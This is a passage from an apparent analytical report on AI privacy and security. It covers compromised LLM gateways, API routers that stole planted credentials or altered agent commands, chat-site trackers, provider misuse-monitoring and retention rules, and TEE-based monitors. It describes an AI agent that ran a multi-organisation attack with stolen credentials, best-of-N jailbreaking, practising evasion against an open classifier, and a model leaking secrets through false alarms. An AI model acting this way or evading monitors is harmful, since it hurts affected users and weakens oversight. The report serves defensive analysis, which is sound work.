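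The March thefts also support part of the case for gateways. The malware collected keys from developers' laptops and build machines, where copies accumulate when each application has its own key. If those machines had held only gateway keys with low spending limits, the thieves would have gained much less, and an administrator could have cancelled the keys from one place. That advantage depends on the gateway being harder to break into than the machines it serves, which was not true of hundreds of the installations that Wiz scanned.

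LiteLLM's record may also look worse than its competitors' because outside researchers can search its public code for flaws and because the company has published unusually frank accounts of its own mistakes. A closed-source gateway with no published flaws isn't necessarily safer.

### Repairs, and the difficulty of updating

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its staff's credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's security investigation team. It compared its recent releases with the public source code and found no tampering in versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. On 30 March it released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system. It also paid Veria Labs to audit the gateway.

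Some of these repairs did not help in October. LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images so that customers could check that they were genuine. But the company's own system built and signed the malicious version, so a valid signature did not guarantee that an image was safe. After that attack, LiteLLM removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and began cancelling all its credentials. By 15 November it had switched to a signing method that does not depend on a stored key. This leaves no stored signing key to steal, but it would probably not stop an attacker who controlled the release system.

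One protective change caused an outage. In August LiteLLM changed the gateway to mask credentials in its records of failed requests, but a mistake made those records roughly double in size with every retry. When an AI provider and a supporting database failed at the same time in September, one customer's gateways ran out of memory and crashed dozens of times over two days.

Customers also have to decide how quickly to install new versions. Waiting a day before each update would have protected them from both malicious releases, which were available for less than three hours. But attackers began exploiting the database flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, so that wait would have left little time to install the fix. LiteLLM plans to permanently adopt its practice of sharing fixes for its most severe flaws privately first, which would give customers longer to update before attackers can study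 the fixes. It has promised this to enterprise customers and is still considering how to include users of its free version.

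## API routers, chat sites and what outside parties did with AI conversations

LiteLLM's failures involved intruders, but a company that already handles the text can misuse it without breaking in. Researchers have tested two kinds of company with that access. API routers forward requests to AI providers and can read them in plaintext. Trackers are advertising and analytics services whose code runs inside chat websites. The rates below show what can happen to a conversation once another party has access to it, but they do not apply to inspection services that a customer hires under contract, because neither routers nor trackers are safety scanners.

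### Planted credentials in 428 API routers

People use routers to reach many models through one account, to save money, or because an AI provider doesn't sell in their country. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

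*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the procedure. For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected an AI agent, which worked on programming tasks in a sandbox (an isolated computer). The agent carried out every instruction that came back through the router, while monitoring software checked for unexpected network connections, file changes and new programs. A second agent classified anything suspicious as harmless, possibly malicious or confirmed malicious.

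The researchers also planted bait in the traffic, including Amazon cloud credentials that they monitored and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing less than $50. They counted a cloud credential as misused only if someone later used it.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered a response to insert malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
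| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that 18 routers, about 4%, misused credentials. Nine routers, about 2%, altered responses by replacing part of the model's output with a command or software package that an attacker controlled. This is most dangerous for agents, which may run the command without showing it to anyone.

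The paid routers look safer with credentials, but 28 is a small sample. If they misused credentials as often as the free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases more than a quarter of the time. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out services for large companies.

### Copying that the test could not detect

Both counts are minimums, because other routers may have acted only under conditions that the tests never met. Two of the free routers hid their alterations. One made none during the first 50 requests, and the other made them only in certain sessions where the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

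A router could also save every prompt and still return perfect answers. A planted credential reveals copying only when someone uses it, and most private text contains nothing that would reveal copying in the same way. If a router's operator kept Helen Marsh's diagnosis, neither she nor the hospital would see any sign of it. The study therefore does not estimate how many routers stored or read conversations.

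The test also could not always identify which router stole the bait, because one router may buy its access from another, which buys from a third. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that customers typically configure only the first router and cannot see the rest of the route. A router in the table may have passed the bait to a later router that stole it.

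Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and strangers built them into working services. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and received roughly 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and responses. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. The people in those sessions had presumably signed up with some other service and could not have known that researchers could read their work.

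The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers, but a less scrupulous owner could have kept everything. For confidentiality, I would weigh this result more heavily than the counts of misconduct, because real users' conversations reached a party they had never chosen.

Liu and colleagues want AI providers to sign their responses, so that an agent could detect any changes to them. A signature would not prevent copying, since the router reads the prompt before the provider receives it. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* calls the routers' access a structural problem that detection alone cannot solve. Xie and colleagues would instead run the router inside hardware that hides the text from its operator.

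### Changed answers and unexplained charges

A November study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 routers, which it calls relays, that are easier for Western customers to buy from. All had English websites and accepted credit cards or PayPal. Each offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than OpenAI and Anthropic do, and ten charged the same or more.

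The researchers put the same questions to each relay and to the official services, five times each, and compared how often the answers were right. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others because their accuracy differed enough from that of the official services. The gap between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, they flagged six of the nine again. In the worst case, a relay selling Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the official service.

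A relay might score badly because it had switched to a cheaper model or because it had added its own instructions, and the test could not distinguish between the two. A switch would also affect privacy, because the prompt might then go to a company the customer had not chosen and whose terms the customer had never seen.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. One question counted as 36 tokens at OpenAI and about 4,400 at three of the relays. The relays may have added hidden text to the prompt or counted tokens differently. Only one of the five let the researchers check its charges against an account balance, and it billed for the extra tokens.

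Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses. This is compatible with the earlier study, because if 2% of routers alter responses, a sample of 20 routers would include none that do about two times in three. The requests also carried no credentials and did not come from a working agent, so they gave a dishonest operator little to steal or attack. Wu and colleagues state that their comparisons cannot show whether a relay stores or deletes messages.

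### Chat sites that sent conversations to trackers

Trackers are other companies' code, which the owner of a chat site usually adds to count visitors, measure advertising or find faults. They can read what the page displays. On a news site, a tracker might report a headline. A chat site generates a title for each conversation, such as "Letter about hepatitis C diagnosis", and often uses it as the title of the web page, which the tracker then reports. TLS does not prevent this because the tracker runs in the browser, where the text is readable.

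For *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chat platforms in May 2026, working from the eastern United States. Twenty-five were general chatbots and 17 specialised in education, health or law. The researchers created accounts, accepted cookies and typed in prepared prompts. They then searched the browser's outgoing traffic for the prompts and the titles the platforms generated, and counted only transmissions to advertising and tracking companies.

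| What the platform sent to trackers | General (25) | Specialised (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 |
| Exact prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Title or prompt, and the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Conversation text and email address to the same company | 8 | 7 |

In total, 21 platforms sent titles and nine sent exact prompts. One health service sent the exact text of a prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping. But health services were the least likely of the specialised platforms to send conversation text. One of seven did, compared with five of seven in education and two of four in law.

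The email addresses make the titles more revealing. Many platforms sent a hash, a scrambled version of the address, but a company that already knows the address can compute the same hash and match the two. For 15 platforms, one company received both the conversation text and the email address. In eight cases, the two arrived together or shared an identifier such as a cookie. In the other seven, the company would have had to infer the link, for example from the user's IP address.

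Bekos and colleagues examined nine general platforms more closely to see which actions triggered the transmissions. Six sent conversation text as soon as the user submitted a prompt, and all nine did so when the user reopened an earlier conversation. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google.

Most of this collection was probably unintended. The trackers used the same methods as on ordinary websites, where a page title is rarely private. Several platforms said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, while trackers on their pages collected conversation text. TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers reported the problem, and ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers before they submitted their paper.

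An earlier test found that some trackers also received the model's answers. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Seventeen shared some data with third parties, usually a link to the conversation or an identifier for it. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the prompt and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service, which records what appears on a page so the site's owner can see how people use it.

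Bekos and colleagues later found only titles leaving Genspark and ChatOn. The sites may have changed, or the results may differ because Jazlan's group decompressed the captured data before searching it. Jazlan and colleagues also tested the private modes that seven of the chatbots offered and found that none exposed conversation text or the user's identity to a third party.

### Links to whole conversations, and European law

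In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues studied nine chat services for IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They found 44 outside organisations across the services' websites and Android apps. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots. Some services let anyone with the link open a conversation, so a tracker that received the link could have read the whole conversation.

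LeakyLM, a website where the institute published earlier findings about four services, reported that Grok conversations by people without an account were always public, and that Grok sent conversation links to Google even when users refused optional cookies. Refusing them did stop several other trackers. Claude sent conversation links to Intercom, a customer-support service, regardless of the user's cookie choice, but only the conversation's owner could open the links unless the owner had shared it.

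The researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence that trackers read conversations. In *LeakyLM*, a reply to the website, the blogger ndurner argues that the institute overstated its case, because only Grok and some Perplexity links could have given a tracker access to the content. That is a fair criticism of the claims about ChatGPT and Claude, but a conversation's title can itself be sensitive, and LeakyLM found that ChatGPT sent the titles of logged-in free users' conversations to Google.

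Oliveira and colleagues also assess these practices under the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law that covers cookies and electronic communications. They consider when trackers start, how sites obtain consent, and whether they disclose conversations or link them to a person's identity. They reported their findings to European data protection authorities.

In *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), IMDEA Networks had raised two legal concerns about the first four services. It saw no clear legal basis for sharing the data, and it thought the services told users too little about the sharing. LeakyLM adds that Claude may have breached the GDPR's data minimisation rule, which limits companies to the personal data they need, by sending users' names and email addresses to Intercom even when those users never opened the support window. These are the researchers'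 arguments, and a regulator or court could disagree.

Browser tests have a limit similar to that of the router studies, because neither they nor ad blockers can detect data that a chat site forwards from its own servers. LeakyLM found settings for this kind of forwarding on Claude and Grok. The tests also end when the data reaches the tracker, so they cannot show how long Google or Meta kept a title or what either company did with it.

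### Evidence on contracted inspection services

None of these studies tested a scanner that an organisation had hired to check its prompts. Liu's sample was mostly free routers from public lists, and many trackers belong to companies that make money from advertising. An inspection company has a contract with its customer and would probably lose business if it misused the text. Deliberate theft is therefore probably rarer among inspection companies, but these studies did not measure it.

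Accidental disclosure is harder to dismiss, because the chat sites leaked text through ordinary software working as designed. An inspection company's dashboard, where a hospital's security staff read stored prompts, may also be a web page. If the company installed a session replay tool on that page without masking the text, the tool could copy the prompts to another company. The studies did not examine such dashboards.

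The evidence so far on contracted services comes mainly from the companies' own documents, such as Check Point's privacy sheet and Google's guide to logging. These documents are useful, particularly if the contract makes their terms binding, but they do not measure what happens to the text. A customer would also need to know whether deletion extends to backups and how often the company's staff open stored prompts.

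Customers should also ask for a list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle data on the vendor's behalf, though such lists can be incomplete. Jazlan and colleagues compared chatbots' privacy policies with the traffic they recorded and found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn each named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving conversation text. Claude and OpenRouter listed a broad range of the third parties on their sites. This is the closest any of these studies came to checking written terms against practice, and it covered consumer websites.

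An independent auditor with access to the vendor's systems could go further by inspecting storage, deletion records and staff access. The audit's value would depend on which systems the auditor examined and for how long. The router and tracker studies include no such audit, so they cannot show how closely contracted scanners follow their retention terms.

A hospital could run part of the router test on its scanner by sending monitored credentials through it and checking whether anyone uses them. That might catch a thief, but it would not reveal an employee of the inspection company who read Helen Marsh's diagnosis and did nothing with it.

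## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

AI providers also check prompts, and some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, in which the provider promises not to keep their prompts and responses after processing a request. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models in June 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had found a way to keep offering ZDR, and Anthropic adopted a similar plan less than two weeks later.

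Zero data retention limits only storage, but the provider's computers still process the text. Customers need the provider's approval to get it, and it has exceptions. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store text to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their terms because they wanted to look for misuse across many conversations. A monitor cannot do that if it retains nothing from earlier ones.

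### Misuse spread over many conversations

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student. Together they might be preparation for a cyberattack, although a security engineer could easily ask both.

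Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through. A single variation gives a classifier little evidence of an attack, but hundreds of nearly identical prompts in a row are easy to spot.

Stolen API keys, like those the LiteLLM malware collected, pose a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that each of a thief's requests looks ordinary on its own. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to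 the next.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Instead of the full text, a provider could keep a running count of each customer's safety warnings, which would reveal hundreds of failed jailbreaks. But the count would miss Houze's attacker if neither conversation produced a warning. To catch that person, a monitor would need the earlier text or a fairly detailed summary of it.

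### Anthropic's rule for its most capable models

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It applies to "covered models", whose abilities Anthropic considers a substantial advance and a greater risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Fable is generally available and has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

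Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers its covered models, and its list of those models describes this as a minimum. The text is then deleted automatically unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored text stays with Amazon or Google.

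Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, so nothing changed for those users. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to accept retention to use the new models. They could keep ZDR for older models and turn on retention in only one part of their account.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of a reason to open them, so there may be others. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data. Other customers have to trust Anthropic to check the log and act on what it finds.

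In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules, but considered retention essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

There is a strong case for keeping some history, but a weaker one for setting the period at 30 days. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that detection needs exactly 30 days. A burst of jailbreak attempts would probably show up within hours, while a patient attacker could outlast the window by spreading the work over several months.

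### Why customers objected

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 organisations. They generally understood why Anthropic wanted to monitor across conversations, but many, especially in regulated industries, found data retention hard to accept. A bank that lets another company store its confidential data may have to notify all its customers, revise contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits.

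Human review was another problem, though Help Net Security concludes that customers objected to who did it rather than to the review itself. Rules often restrict who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or a bank's non-public information. Many customers wanted their own staff to review anything the monitor flagged, because those staff already had the necessary training and clearance.

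Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule prompted companies like Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. The GDPR concerns personal data, and it lets companies store that data if they have a legal basis and keep it no longer than necessary. Willing therefore overstates the problem by writing that regulated companies could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes this kind of retention as awkward to approve under the GDPR, which seems more accurate.

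If the invented hospital had used Fable directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would have stored Helen Marsh's diagnosis for 30 days under the rule. If a classifier had flagged the prompt by mistake, an Anthropic reviewer could have read it.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. Its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluated each interaction separately, and PSP adds an automated review across related ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design that works roughly as follows:

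1. The customer sends a prompt, and the model answers as usual.
2. The text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal, a short output that gives the category of activity and its severity in place of the text.
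5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records.

For Houze's attacker, the signal might be just "cyberattack, high", with no mention of the software the person had asked about. OpenAI's staff would not see the conversations even after the flag.

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when customers upload them. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even under ZDR, because US law requires the company to report apparent abuse images. The classifier can be wrong, so a reviewer may sometimes see an innocent picture, such as a clinical photograph from a children's hospital.

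### What OpenAI has released since

OpenAI had promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, reports that a phased rollout to API customers began on 22 September. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to an appendix of the white paper.

Convective also summarises OpenAI's implementation guide, which is more specific than the August announcement. PSP saves an interaction when a safety classifier refers it for further review or when a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location.

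A customer with zero data retention may therefore hold a 30-day archive that it did not have before. Because of the sampling, Helen Marsh's diagnosis could end up there even though no classifier had flagged anything. The hospital would control access to the archive but would also have to protect it.

The encryption keys also offer limited protection. If the customer uses its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record, which should stop a curious employee or a thief who copies the storage from reading it. But the automated review has to read the text, so a computer must first decrypt it, and the customer then depends on how OpenAI has built and secured the monitor.

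OpenAI also reserves the right to deny a particular customer ZDR for a model, after written notice, and describes two replacements. Under Private Retention, it keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, its staff may read text that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules. OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

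These terms make the August promise conditional. A hospital could sign up expecting that nobody at OpenAI would read a flagged prompt, and later have to choose between accepting human review and giving up a model.

### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Customers can store the monitored text in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this text for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, and send any flags to the customer's staff. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has not stated how long the window is.

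Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR. It kept its real-time checks on their traffic but gave up the stored history it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Customer pressure and OpenAI's competing offer were probably important reasons for this decision.

EFS was in public beta by late November. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. Customers can retrieve it from their storage or feed it into their security software. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud companies' staff can review the conversations. Anthropic had announced support for Microsoft's platform in September, but it was not yet available.

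Organisations outside these arrangements remain under the 30-day rule. Anthropic lists customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options within EFS, so a hospital that wanted to rule out human review by Anthropic would apparently have to choose fully automated review.

| Arrangement | Where the stored text is | Who at the provider may read it |
|---|---|---|
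| Anthropic, standard 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options on | The customer's cloud account | Nobody |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | The customer's cloud account | Nobody, except for flagged images |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure | Nobody, unless the law requires it, except for flagged images |
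| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | Staff, if a classifier flags the text |

### Acting on an alert without the text

Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer can open a flagged conversation and may find that the supposed attacker is a hospital's security team testing its own network. OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, so it must either decide from those whether to restrict the account or ask the customer to explain. In August, Gogia said the companies differed over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has moved much closer to OpenAI's position.

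Leaving the case with the customer works well when the customer is the victim, because a company wants to know if a thief is using its API key, and its staff can quickly find out whether a colleague sent a suspicious request. But a company that used a model to prepare an attack would receive the alert about itself and could decline to share anything.

Both providers reduce this risk by limiting the arrangements to eligible organisations. OpenAI can also act on the signal alone or impose Safety Retention. Anthropic's announcement gives more detail about what customers receive from EFS than about what Anthropic receives, so it is hard to judge how the company would deal with a customer that ignored its alerts.

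A wrong decision also does more harm when the provider has no text. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing relevant information, but to show that it did nothing wrong, the hospital might have to give OpenAI the conversation that ZDR had kept private. Anthropic's announcement of EFS does not describe an appeals process.

Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under EFS, the customer has to staff this review. Neither company's announcement gives a false positive rate. If the hospital sent 100,000 prompts a month and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, its security staff would have to investigate ten harmless prompts a month.

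Those staff would be reading their colleagues' prompts. Some employees might prefer that a stranger at Anthropic, rather than a coworker, read their prompts, particularly those about their health or a complaint about a manager.

### Checking the companies' promises

Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible because security companies have worked with indirect indicators for a generation, but sees verification as the hard part. In August, The Next Web made a similar point about OpenAI's claim that the system could find patterns across conversations without any employee reading them. Until the white paper appeared, nobody outside the company could examine that claim.

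Outsiders can use the white paper to criticise the design, but not to verify that the working system follows it. Customers can check part of this themselves by inspecting the records in their own storage and their audit logs, which should show when the monitor opens a record. But they cannot see whether the monitor keeps a copy of the decrypted text or whether OpenAI receives more than the category and severity.

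An independent auditor could examine the provider's systems, and remote attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of which program is running, could provide more continuous proof. OpenAI is interested in this approach. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, presents encryption and attestation as stronger guarantees than a written policy, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a problem because a provider could change the monitor after an auditor has approved it.

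### Stored conversations in court

A court can override a company's retention policy. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, including conversations that users had deleted. By OpenAI's account, it did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had not stored their text. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

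The court also ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Conversations can also become evidence against the user. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect documents the defendant had created with Claude about his defence. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. Investigators had found the documents on devices they seized from him, so a shorter retention period at Anthropic would not have prevented them from getting the documents.

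Storing conversations under the customer's control therefore changes which lawsuits can expose them. If someone sued OpenAI or Anthropic, the company would have no copy of the hospital's prompts to hand over. But if a patient sued the hospital, the patient's lawyers could ask for the prompts in the hospital's storage, and the hospital might have to keep them beyond the usual 30 days.

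## Monitoring inside hardware that hides the text from its operator

OpenAI's customers can look at the records in their own storage, but they can't see what Private Safety Processing does with a conversation after decrypting it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could give them some evidence of this. A TEE hides data from the machine's operator, so a scanner running inside one can read a prompt without revealing it to the scanner's owner. Remote attestation lets the customer's computer check which program is running in the TEE before sending any text.

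### How a laptop checks the scanner

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common hardware design that encrypts data whenever it leaves the processor for main memory. The encryption key stays in the chip, where no software can read it, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted text. Each chip also has its own secret key for signing statements, and the chip maker certifies that those signatures come from a genuine chip.

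Suppose an inspection company ran its scanner in a TEE for the invented hospital. Checking the prompt about Helen Marsh would go roughly like this:

1. The company publishes the scanner's source code. Anyone can build the program from it and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. The company starts the scanner inside the TEE, and the chip calculates the hash of the program it has loaded. Engineers call this the measurement. The scanner then creates a private key, which never leaves the TEE, and a matching public key.
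3. The employee's laptop sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and the scanner's public key.
4. The laptop checks that a genuine chip signed the statement, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the measurement matches the published program. If any check fails, the laptop sends nothing.
5. The laptop encrypts the prompt so that only the scanner can decrypt it. The company's other computers pass it along without being able to read it.
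6. The scanner decrypts and classifies the prompt inside the TEE, releases a verdict such as "allowed", and erases the text.

A guardrail based on a language model usually needs a GPU as well. Nvidia's H100 has a mode that encrypts the data passing between it and the main processor, and attestation can cover both chips. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system for running models this way and tests it with Llama-3-8B on an H100. The extra work for each request came to less than 10% of the GPU's computing time, not counting any slowdown from the protected hardware itself. Homomorphic encryption is far slower. *OpenPcc* cites one system that uses it and produces only about one token every five seconds.

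Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless. A scanner whose published code forwarded every prompt to an advertising company would pass all the laptop's checks, so someone the hospital trusts has to read the code first.

### Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring

Reading a monitor's code may not reveal what it looks for. An AI company can give a classifier a written description of what to flag, and changing that description can switch the same classifier from searching for bioweapons to searching for political opinions. Customers normally can't see the description. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (Penchas et al., 2026) proposes that the AI company and the customer both sign it.

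The signed document, or Plan, specifies the input data, each step of the computation and the permitted output. An open-source language model carries out the Plan inside a TEE. *Auditor in a box*, a blog post by one of the designers, explains how this arrangement could give AI companies some of the history they lose under zero data retention (ZDR).

The AI company would store conversations in encrypted form, and only the TEE would hold the key. To look for misuse, the company would submit a question to the program in the TEE, which would run it only if it fell within the signed scope and release only the agreed kind of answer. If the hospital had agreed to searches for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the program should reject a question about which employees had mentioned a trade union. Adding that subject would require new signatures from both sides.

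This would let a monitor connect suspicious questions from different conversations without anyone at the AI company reading them. The designers call it "ZDR-lite" and acknowledge that it is no longer zero retention, because the encrypted logs are kept and could leak.

The strictest limit is on the output, which a few lines of ordinary code can restrict to a single yes or no per run, whatever the language model generates. But a company that asked one question a day would collect 365 answers a year, and even one answer can be sensitive, such as whether a particular employee has hepatitis.

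The limit on questions is looser. In the designers' example, a language model decides whether a question fits the agreed policy, so a carefully worded question might be approved even if it breaks the policy.

A bigger weakness is that the AI company encrypts the logs itself. Unless the main model also runs in a TEE, the company's servers handle the plaintext first, and the monitor's attestation can't prove that the servers kept no other copy. To address this problem, the designers suggest regular audits by an independent auditor with access to the whole system.

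### What the prototype has shown

The designers' prototype runs example Plans from start to finish in a real TEE. In one, a user uploads a batch of her own chats, and a fictional AI company may ask only what percentage are about work rather than personal matters. An open model sorts the chats, then a filter checks for personal details and withholds counts for groups smaller than three. The company receives only the totals.

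The example shows that the protocol can run, but not that it protects the text or that the classifier is accurate. Anyone can sign in to the public demonstration as either party and see both sides' data. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the guarantees has tried, and the post gives no error rates or running times.

### Appeals and rehearsed attacks

A customer that wants to contest one of OpenAI's safety signals may have to give OpenAI the conversation. Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring would instead handle appeals inside the TEE. The customer could correct the data, for instance by fixing a typo that triggered the classifier, and rerun the check. It could also propose a second question to clear up the misunderstanding, such as whether an apparent reference to a public figure was really a product name. A public ledger would record each attempt without the text, so a long series of failed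 appeals would look suspicious.

The designers think this could resolve "basically any dispute", because a wrongly flagged party should have evidence in its favour. That seems too optimistic. A hospital can probably show that a suspicious request came from its own security team, but a student who asked about a toxin out of curiosity may have no evidence beyond the question itself.

If the classifier is open, an attacker can practice evading it on a private copy. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models, or letting each side add a secret filter that can read the text but return only a few bits of information. A reader of *Auditor in a box* proposed using a closed model instead, but pointed out that it could leak secrets to its owner by encoding them in false alarms.

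### API routers in TEEs

API routers normally read everything they forward. In June 2026 Xie and colleagues published AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read the traffic. A small program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) receives each prompt and passes it to the AI provider unchanged. Login, billing and the choice of account stay on the operator's ordinary server, which receives the number of tokens each customer used but not the text. The protected program has a fixed list of destinations, so the operator can't redirect the text. Software on the customer's computer does not send a prompt until attestation succeeds.

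In tests, four kinds of attack worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS: altering the model's commands, substituting malicious software packages, making such changes only in selected sessions, and collecting passwords.

| Measurement | Added time (median) |
|---|---|
| Small request, same relay without a TEE | 3.7 milliseconds |
| Small request, AEGIS | 5.7 milliseconds |
| 1-megabyte request, AEGIS | 52 milliseconds |
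| 4-megabyte request, AEGIS | 183 milliseconds |

Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The AI providers in the tests typically took about a second to respond, so few users would notice the added delay.

The protected program is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer or a coding agent to review. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code, Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. They do not treat this small trial as proof that a review would catch everything.

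AEGIS doesn't scan prompts, and the AI provider still reads them. A hospital could ask for a guardrail inside the same trusted execution environment (TEE), but the protected program would then include a language model, whose behaviour nobody can check by reading code line by line.

### Recording every disclosure

An AI agent running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) often has to send some of a user's information outside it, for example to search the web, and the agent's provider may want safety signals. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) propose that the system should record each disclosure's exact contents, recipient and reason before anything leaves the TEE. Their design, CORDE, keeps these records in a log that runs in a separate TEE, where users can read the entries about their own data and detect missing or altered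 ones.

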